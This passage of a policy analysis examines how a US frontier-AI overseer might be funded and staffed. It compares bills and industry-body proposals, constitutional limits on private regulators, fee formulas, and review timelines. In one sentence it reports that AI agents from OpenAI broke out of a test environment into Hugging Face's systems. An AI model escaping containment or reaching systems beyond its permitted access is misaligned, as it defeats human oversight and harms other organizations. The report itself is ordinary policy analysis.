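| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers might pay the salaries of evaluators under the Commerce Department | Company draft, reported in October |
| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers would hire licensed IVOs | House bill, introduced in July |
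| California's SB 813 | Developers would hire licensed IVOs | Accounts conflict |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | State-licensed examiners would assess developers; payer unclear | New York bill, introduced in October |
| Hassabis's standards body | Industry would supply most of the money | Proposal, made in July |
| FINRA-style body | Presumably, member companies would pay dues | Plan developed with the US Treasury |
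| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's body | Presumably, the companies would fund it | Reported in September as a plan |

Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan is the closest to an ordinary user fee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a charter, renewed every ten years. Congress would approve companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve the rest and supervise compliance. Charter fees would fund the Authority.

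Jayapal modeled the plan on bank charters, which were also the source of the trouble at the Office of Thrift Supervision. Under her plan, companies would have no rival federal agency to switch to. But if the Authority collected a fixed fee per charter, it would earn more by approving more small companies. The outline doesn't define "AI company," so nobody can yet estimate how many would pay.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for a federal agency. The company's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, would put independent evaluators under the Commerce Department. The evaluators would judge whether a model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage, and only the department could then ask a federal court to halt the model. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models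 Can Be Halted*, a critical summary of Politico's report, objects that AI labs could end up paying the evaluators' salaries. Anthropic replied that the bill contained sensible policies the company had been promoting to lawmakers since June.

The bill's effect would depend on details that aren't in the summary. A lab could punish a strict evaluator if it paid its evaluators directly and could ask for different ones, but not if the Commerce Department hired the evaluators, assigned them to labs and collected the cost from all labs.

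The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would have the largest AI developers hire independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private assessors licensed by the government. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan. He and his colleagues drew it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Developers' duties would grow with their size and would include independent audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors also want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, so the bill could displace much of what New York's assessment is meant to fund.

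California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. An early version would have given developers that passed an IVO's checks some protection from lawsuits. Accounts conflict on whether the bill became law. The Paypers' November 2026 rundown of state frontier AI laws includes California's SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports, but not SB 813. The omission is weak evidence that SB 813 isn't in force.

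Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, requires independent audits of AI developers' compliance with their safety plans. The developers will presumably pay the auditors, as companies do for financial audits.

A New York bill introduced in late October would require private, state-licensed "frontier examiners" to evaluate developers' safety practices, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would also let DIGIT limit the computing power that developers use for training. The bill covers companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, which would include well-funded companies with no products on sale. If the state also used that definition for the assessment, these companies would have to start paying it. The article doesn't specify who would pay the examiners.

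The plans for industry bodies are the vaguest. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded mostly by industry. Another plan, developed with the US Treasury, would copy FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organization. In September, news outlets reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint body. No statute gives any of these proposed bodies the power to force a developer to join, pay or open its files.

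The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and New York's two-year session runs through the end of 2026, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that haven't passed by then. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of the party's AI legislation is still unclear and that states may move faster. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors in both parties, which gives it a better chance of being reintroduced than most.

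### Could Congress give a private body this power?

An industry-funded private regulator would face a constitutional objection that DIGIT and a federal agency would not. Congress may let an agency charge an industry for the cost of regulating it, as the Supreme Court held in the pipeline case. Giving that power to private companies is more doubtful, especially if they would regulate their competitors.

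The Supreme Court struck down a similar arrangement in *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which Congress had let the largest coal producers, together with a majority of the miners, set hours and wages for everyone else in the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised coal law under which boards of producers assisted a federal commission by proposing minimum prices, which the commission could approve, change or reject.

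An AI body run by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would closely resemble the first coal law if Congress made its rules binding on other developers. It would be closer to the second if a federal agency could reject and rewrite those rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's.

Recent cases have tested how much control the government must have over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress let a private, industry-funded authority write and enforce safety rules for horse racing. A federal appeals court held the law unconstitutional in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could check only whether the authority's rules were consistent with the statute. Congress then let the commission change the rules. One appeals court accepted the amended law, but the court that had struck down the original objected in 2024 that the authority could still investigate and punish people without enough supervision. FINRA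 faced the same objection in the Alpine Securities case. The Supreme Court sent the horse-racing disputes back to the lower courts in June 2025.

Just before that, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the charge that telephone companies pay to subsidize service in rural and poor areas. A private company with industry representatives on its board estimates how much the program needs, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the charge. The Court held that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance even though it had set no maximum sum, and that the private company only gave advice.

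The cases suggest that a FINRA-style AI body could survive a constitutional challenge if a federal agency approved its rules, fees and serious punishments. That would make the body less appealing, because the agency would need staff who understood frontier models well enough to disagree with it, and hiring such people is the problem a private regulator is supposed to solve. A body with no statute avoids the constitutional question because joining it is voluntary. But its members are competitors, so they might face an antitrust suit if they agreed to delay their models.

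The same question applies less strongly to IVOs. An IVO that only reports its findings to a government agency isn't exercising government power. If a developer needed an IVO's certificate to release a model, or if the certificate protected it from lawsuits, a court would probably examine more closely who had licensed the IVO and who could overrule it.

### The dispute over industry money

Critics see a conflict of interest in every form of industry funding, but the forms differ in whether the developer can choose its overseer. A developer subject to a compulsory charge such as New York's pays the same regulator however strict it is. Most IVO plans let the developer choose its assessor, so an assessor known to be strict may lose clients to a more lenient one. Washington Mutual could similarly threaten to leave the Office of Thrift Supervision, but it would have had to change its charter to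 do so, while an AI developer would only have to let a contract expire.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether changing how auditors are chosen and paid makes their reports more accurate. Factories in Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. For two years, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues changed the rules for a random group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a set fee from a central pool, and had some of their readings checked. Auditors working under the old rules often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new rules led to far fewer false passes, and the factories cut their pollution.

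The factories' money wasn't necessarily the problem, since fees on the factories could fund a central pool. The experiment simultaneously changed who picked the auditor, how the auditor was paid and whether anyone checked the work, so it can't show which change mattered most. Pollution is also easier to check than a claim that a model can't help someone build a weapon. Still, a licensing law for IVOs could copy all three changes at low cost.

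Another objection is that these requirements could put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. Writing safety plans, hiring auditors and paying dues cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, and the large companies would probably write most of an industry body's rules. This resembles the control over entry that Stigler described. New York's $500 million threshold partly addresses the objection by sparing small developers the assessment, but it also exempts small companies whose models may be just as dangerous.

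Supporters of industry funding reply that the government is too slow. There is some evidence for this in New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and announced the first full-time employee of its new office nine months later. In the meantime, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Companies could set up their own body faster, but it could examine only what its members agreed to show it, while DIGIT can require reports from unwilling developers.

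Supporters also say that only industry money can pay for the necessary experts. The general federal pay scale stops just under $200,000 a year, and leading AI researchers can earn many times that. But an agency that collects fees can still be bound by the pay scale unless Congress exempts it, as it did the federal bank regulators in 1989. Congress could also exempt an agency funded by taxes.

The need for expertise is harder to dispute. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that examiners need the same technical background as the companies' researchers, so that companies can't "run circles around them." He said the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had limited access to company information and only a few days for their review. More money would have let them hire more people, but it wouldn't have given them more access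 to the company's information.

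## What would the nuclear and drug designs do if applied to AI developers?

Suppose Congress created an AI overseer that had to collect $818.8 million a year in fees, as the NRC does in fiscal 2026, and only five developers were large enough to pay. No bill proposes an overseer of that size. The June 2026 draft of a bipartisan House bill implied about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. That figure comes from *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of a regulatory blueprint that OpenAI published that month. The calculations below use both totals.

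### What five developers would pay

If five developers split the fees equally, each would owe $163.8 million. If one left, the other four would owe $204.7 million each, a quarter more. With a $100 million budget, one developer leaving would raise each remaining bill from $20 million to $25 million.

The largest developers could afford either budget. Anthropic's sales were running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026)). If these two companies paid the whole NRC-sized total, it would take about 0.6 percent of their combined $131 billion. The $100 million budget would take less than 0.1 percent. Actual third-quarter sales were $10 billion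 for OpenAI and about $17 billion for Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, the larger total is about 0.8 percent of a year's revenue, compared with the roughly 2 percent that the owner of a large reactor pays.

Equal shares would be much harder on a small developer. The table instead weights the fees by revenue, using the two reported figures and three invented companies.

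| Developer | Revenue ($ billion a year) | Share of $818.8 million | Share of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 81 | $414.5 million | $50.6 million |
| OpenAI | 50 | $255.9 million | $31.3 million |
| Company C (invented) | 20 | $102.4 million | $12.5 million |
| Company D (invented) | 8 | $40.9 million | $5.0 million |
| Company E (invented) | 1 | $5.1 million | $0.6 million |

Splitting the larger total equally would take 16 percent of Company E's revenue. A fee weighted by revenue would take about half a percent of each company's revenue, but the overseer would then get half its income from Anthropic. Washington Mutual never supplied more than 15 percent of its regulator's income. If Company E left, the other companies' bills would rise by 0.6 percent, but if Anthropic left, they would double, and OpenAI would owe $518 million.

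Developers would also argue about what counts as revenue. When customers buy through a cloud company, Anthropic reports the whole sale, while OpenAI reports only its own share of some such sales, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). If each sold $10 billion this way and the cloud companies kept 30 percent, Anthropic would report $10 billion and OpenAI $7 billion. With a fee of half a percent, Anthropic would pay about $15 million more for identical sales. The problem is bigger for Google, because most of its parent company's revenue comes from advertising. If the formula counted all of it, Google would probably pay more than all the other developers combined.

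### One overseer under three designs

Under the NRC's design, Congress would set the total fees and the overseer would divide them among the five developers. Under the FDA's design, the developers and the overseer would negotiate the fees every five years, in return for reviews that finish within 30 days.

Membership could also be optional. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting developers choose whether to submit to a private body licensed by the government. Those that do would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. In the paper's example, the body costs $100 million a year, and its five members pay $20 million each.

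Suppose a developer objects to a demanding new test and threatens to leave. Under the nuclear design, it could escape the fee only by giving up its American customers, assuming the law covered every model sold in the country, and its departure would not change the regulator's income. The developer would do better to lobby Congress for a smaller regulatory budget. With five equal payers, each would save 20 cents for every dollar Congress cut, while the owner of a single reactor saves about one cent. AI developers would therefore have much more reason than reactor owners to lobby for cuts, and with so few of them, none could rely on the others to do it.

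In a negotiated design, a developer's departure halfway through the five years would have the same effect if the law kept total fees steady, as the drug law does. At renewal, though, one developer could hold up the whole agreement. Drug companies bargain through trade associations that speak for many firms. If Anthropic paid half the fees and opposed a deal, it would hardly count as an agreement with industry, and Congress might hesitate to enact it.

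The threat to leave is most credible where membership is optional. Suppose the legal protection saves a developer $60 million a year in expected claims, and dues are $20 million. The developer is then $40 million a year better off as a member, so it will stay until the body's demands cost it more than that. If a new model would add $5 billion a year in sales, a three-day delay costs $41 million. The protection would have to be worth far more than $60 million a year to keep a developer in a strict body.

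Ball also wants the government to license several competing bodies, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. A developer could then change bodies and keep its protection, as banks could change charters. *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes one safeguard in a similar proposal, under which every member would lose its protection if one member's lapse cost the body its license. This gives careful firms a reason to avoid lax bodies, but it depends on officials being willing to remove protection from several of the largest AI companies at once.

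Suppose that, on day 28 of a review, the overseer finds that a model can help amateurs attack the software that runs power grids, and it wants another 30 days. If the model would add $5 billion a year in sales, the delay costs the developer $411 million in sales, two and a half times its equal share of the larger budget. An overseer with a fixed total budget neither gains nor loses money by taking the extra time. That protects its judgment, but it also means the overseer has no financial reason to hurry when the delay is its own fault.

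The negotiated design is better at preventing delays caused by staff shortages. One developer's gain from a month saved would pay for an extra $100 million of reviewers for four years, so the five would probably offer the money. But when a review ran late, the overseer would be tempted to move staff from work with no deadline, as the FDA did when its reviewers skipped training. Under optional membership, the developer could resign and release the model.

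Finally, suppose the overseer wants to spend $15 million finding out whether chatbots change their users' political opinions. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to address five risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's blueprint doesn't list that risk. Developers might not want the study, since the results could lead to restrictions on their most popular products.

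An overseer that collected a fixed total in fees could do the study if its statute covered the subject, and the developers couldn't withhold the money. They could still ask Congress to cut the research budget, and the NRC's research budget shrank drastically before 1998.

In five-year negotiations, the study would have to compete with faster reviews and more meetings, which the companies paying the fees want. It would never get into the commitment letter, so nobody would need to veto it. For its first ten years, the drug program similarly left out safety monitoring after approval.

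A voluntary body would also need its members' chat records, and a member could resign rather than hand them over. Thomas prefers compulsory membership, with a board seat for each developer, independent directors, and a federal agency with final authority. Developers could not then resign, but a board with a company majority could still decline to pay for the study.

### The staff for a 30-day review

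The American AI Security Act, a House bill introduced on November 10, 2026, would require reviews of about this length. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing them, and again before releasing substantially modified versions. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to check whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

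Suppose a proper review takes 25 specialists full-time for the whole 30 days, with five each on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, nuclear and radiological weapons, loss of control, and the developer's own safeguards. Thirty days contain about 21 working days, so each review takes 4,200 hours. If the five developers each submit six models or major updates a year, the overseer needs 126,000 hours of review a year. An NRC employee provides 1,481 hours of direct work a year. At that rate, the overseer would need 85 reviewers.

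The cost depends mostly on pay. At the NRC's hourly rate, a reviewer costs about $499,000 a year, of which $228,000 is pay and benefits and the rest is support and overhead. Eighty-five reviewers would cost $42 million. If the overseer had to spend $1 million per reviewer on pay and benefits to attract people from AI companies, and support and overhead stayed the same, they would cost $108 million. A $100 million budget would therefore be more than twice what the year's reviews cost at government pay, but slightly too small at the higher pay.

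That assumes the reviews arrive evenly through the year. Competitors often release models within weeks of one another, and five reviews at once would occupy 125 people. Allowing for leave, training and administration, the overseer would need a staff of about 176. With $100 million and the higher pay, it could employ 79, enough for two reviews at a time, and the other three would run late. An overseer with the NRC's fee income could employ about 640 people and handle 18 reviews at once.

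The overseer can't recruit people with security clearances in the month a model arrives, so it would have to employ enough for the busy months. In quiet months, these staff could develop tests or study neglected risks. If developers were negotiating the budget, they might see this as idle time they were paying for.

The definition of a "substantial" modification matters even more than the pay. Ball observes that developers update their models almost weekly. If every update from five developers needed a full review, the overseer would need 737 reviewers to do 260 reviews a year, at a cost of about $940 million at the higher pay. It would have to use automated tests for most updates and save full reviews for the few that add new abilities. Developers would then have a reason to split a big change into several small ones.

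Computing costs are a smaller concern. Khan says that testing a finished model costs little compared with training it, and that the main constraints are scarce experts and secure facilities for classified work. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who sponsored the House bill, says private testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

### When the overseer is late

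Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer could release its model if the government did not finish the review in time. OpenAI's blueprint has a similar rule, though its reviewers could only recommend changes, not block a release. Khan objects that this makes the requirement weakest when the reviewers are most overloaded, and suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission.

The United States has tried automatic permission before. Under the 1938 drug law, the FDA had only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI the way the government regulates aircraft. If the FDA did nothing, the company could begin selling. When a company applied in 1960 to sell an American version of thalidomide, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had doubts but no proof of harm. She kept the drug off the market by repeatedly declaring the application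 incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. Doctors abroad then discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a new drug before a company could sell it.

The rule on missed deadlines also affects whether developers want a larger or smaller overseer. If a developer may release its model when the review is late, a smaller overseer means a lower fee and a better chance of skipping the review. If the developer must wait for the review to finish, a smaller overseer could cost it $411 million a month. Developers would then have good reason to support a larger review staff, as drug companies have done since 1992, and the overseer's funding would be easier to defend.

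The disadvantage is that officials could block a model by doing nothing. In June 2026, export restrictions forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models. The halt lasted from June 12 until July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $11.56 billion, or about $127 million a day. If the two models earned a fifth of that, the 19-day halt cost the company nearly $500 million. A government that wanted to punish a developer could cause similar losses by delaying a review.

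A compromise would be to allow one 30-day extension, during which the developer could release the model only to vetted customers. After that, the developer could release it to everyone unless the overseer persuaded a court to stop it. ARI's plan includes a similar emergency power, under which an order to halt a model lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. The compromise would prevent indefinite delay, but judges might have to rule before the overseer had finished its review.

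The compromise works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. If an open-weight model were released automatically because the regulator missed a deadline, the release couldn't be undone. For these models, it seems better to make the developer wait for the regulator's decision and let it ask a court to order one.

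Any 30-day limit would also be hard to evaluate. Nearly every decision would come close to the deadline, so researchers couldn't repeat the comparisons they made using the FDA's goal dates.

### How AI differs from reactors and drugs

| | Power reactors | Prescription drugs | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Owners of 95 reactors | Makers of about 2,900 products | About five developers |
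| Time for a major review | 18 months, under the 2025 executive order | 10 months after a 60-day check | 30 days, under the House bill |
| How often the product changes | Rarely, over decades | Rarely, once on sale | Almost weekly |
| Main evidence of safety | Engineering analysis and inspections | Controlled trials | No agreed test |

Having few payers gives each of them more influence, but it could also remove the need for private assessors, which governments use when they have too many companies to check themselves. Khan argues that with roughly five frontier developers, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner than it could create a market of licensed private assessors. The developers would then be unable to choose or dismiss their assessor.

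The pay gap is harder to deal with. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and earned more than $6.6 million per employee over the previous year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its workforce had grown by about 170 percent in that year, or roughly nine people a day. At that pace, it could hire all 85 of the overseer's reviewers in less than ten days. The FDA also loses staff to industry, but no single drug company could absorb its review staff so easily.

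Fees could pay for higher salaries if Congress allowed higher pay. Thomas expects an industry-funded body to pay market wages without government limits, though his example, FINRA, draws its $1.3 billion budget from more than 3,000 firms. OpenAI's blueprint proposes using the hiring rules that Congress created for the government's semiconductor program. Khan thinks these rules would speed up recruitment but not close the pay gap, and that the overseer would have to hire from the labs anyway because few people elsewhere have the skills. Conflict-of-interest rules would therefore matter more than at the NRC, but if they were too strict, the overseer might not find enough staff.

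The biggest difference is that AI has no settled test. When the FDA reviews a heart drug, the agency and the manufacturer both know roughly what a convincing trial looks like. *Certified Safe* lists two unsolved problems for AI, which are writing a complete set of requirements that a model must meet before release and designing reliable experiments to show that it meets them. Ball adds that researchers don't fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. Khan finds no accepted way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development.

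An industry-funded overseer without a clear standard could be lenient without anyone being able to prove it. Loose rules caused the same problem at the Office of Thrift Supervision. With AI, the companies paying the fees might also shape the standard. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop measurements together with developers, and Khan warns that whoever writes the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. The overseer has to learn from the companies because they have most of the expertise, but it could still publish its methods, have outsiders check them, and make the final decision itself.

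AI is easier to regulate in at least one respect. The FDA can reanalyze a company's trial data but can't repeat a trial with thousands of patients every time it has doubts. An overseer with full access to a model could rerun the developer's tests in days and add its own. *Certified Safe* also describes the small number of frontier models and their fairly standard development process as good conditions for government approval. But these advantages depend on access, which fees alone don't provide.

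### What safeguards would cost

A fixed formula would stop developers from bargaining over their own bills. But the Office of Thrift Supervision also charged by formula, and it still lost income when a thrift left. The total that the formula divides must therefore stay the same when a developer leaves, as the NRC's does. With a fixed total, the budget wouldn't grow if a sixth developer appeared. Congress could add about $3.6 million, the cost of one review at the higher pay, for each review above 30 a year, but this would give the overseer a small financial reason to classify minor updates as major.

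Public money could pay for research that developers don't want. An $80 million program would cost about 24 cents per American. The case for public funding is strongest for research into new risks and tests, which benefits the public and future developers as well as current fee payers. Taxpayers already fund some of the NRC's work on new kinds of reactor for a similar reason. But Congress could cut this money later. A trigger like the FDA's would protect it, but could leave less money for other parts of the Commerce Department, as it did for the FDA's other programs.

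If the overseer could spend fees on any risk, it would avoid gaps like the one that kept the FDA from using fees to monitor Vioxx. But too much freedom would leave Congress with less control over the overseer, and a court might ask whether the law gave the overseer enough guidance. ARI proposes listing the main risk areas in the statute and letting the regulator add to the list but not remove anything from it, which seems a good balance. Congress could also reserve a tenth of the fees ($82 million in the larger example) for risks that the overseer chooses. Without a reserve, the overseer could study political persuasion but would probably spend the money on overdue reviews.

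Congress could also renew the fees without negotiating with industry. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the FDA's negotiations every five years weaken the agency and that an AI agency should not copy them. The institute says the FDA is answerable to the companies it reviews because it regularly reports to applicants on how it used their fees. That overstates the link between one company and its reviewer, because the FDA pools the fees. But past renewals brought policy changes that support the institute's broader concern about industry's influence.

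Permanent fee authority, like the NRC's, would end the negotiations, but also the regular review of the program and perhaps some of the pressure to act quickly. ARI's plan would instead let the whole system expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, following reviews by the Government Accountability Office. An expiry date could give AI developers more leverage than it gives drug companies. If the FDA lost its fees, drug companies would wait longer for the approvals they need to sell their products. If the lapse of an AI law let developers release models without approval, they could remove their regulator by persuading Congress not to renew the law. The reviews in ARI's plan would be just as useful without the expiry date.

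Disclosure takes few resources and makes every other safeguard easier to check. Without the examiners' written records, investigators could not have shown how the Office of Thrift Supervision failed. The federal government has started badly on disclosure with AI. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

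Some secrecy is necessary, since a detailed report on how a model helps with cyberattacks would be useful to attackers. The overseer could still publish each developer's fees, its own meetings with developers, and the dates and outcome of every review. Khan suggests that developers file an unedited copy of their safety reports with the regulator, so that someone outside the company can check what they removed from the public version. Stricter disclosure might make developers less candid in meetings, but the overseer would depend less on their candor if it had mandatory access to the models.

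If Congress used private assessors, it would need further rules. Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. This would prevent labs from paying for a favorable result but may still let them replace a strict evaluator. ARI would send the fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotate assessors, and have the government choose one of each developer's two assessors once the market matured. Its plan resembles the rules that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more accurate.

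ARI would also cap the share of an assessor's income that comes from any one developer. That rule is sensible for accountants with hundreds of clients, but with five developers, an assessor that earned all its income from them would get at least 20 percent from one of them. A cap below 20 percent would force assessors to find other business, and a cap above it would permit more dependence on one payer than the Office of Thrift Supervision had on Washington Mutual. Paying assessors from a common fund would help more, provided that the regulator also chose the assessors.
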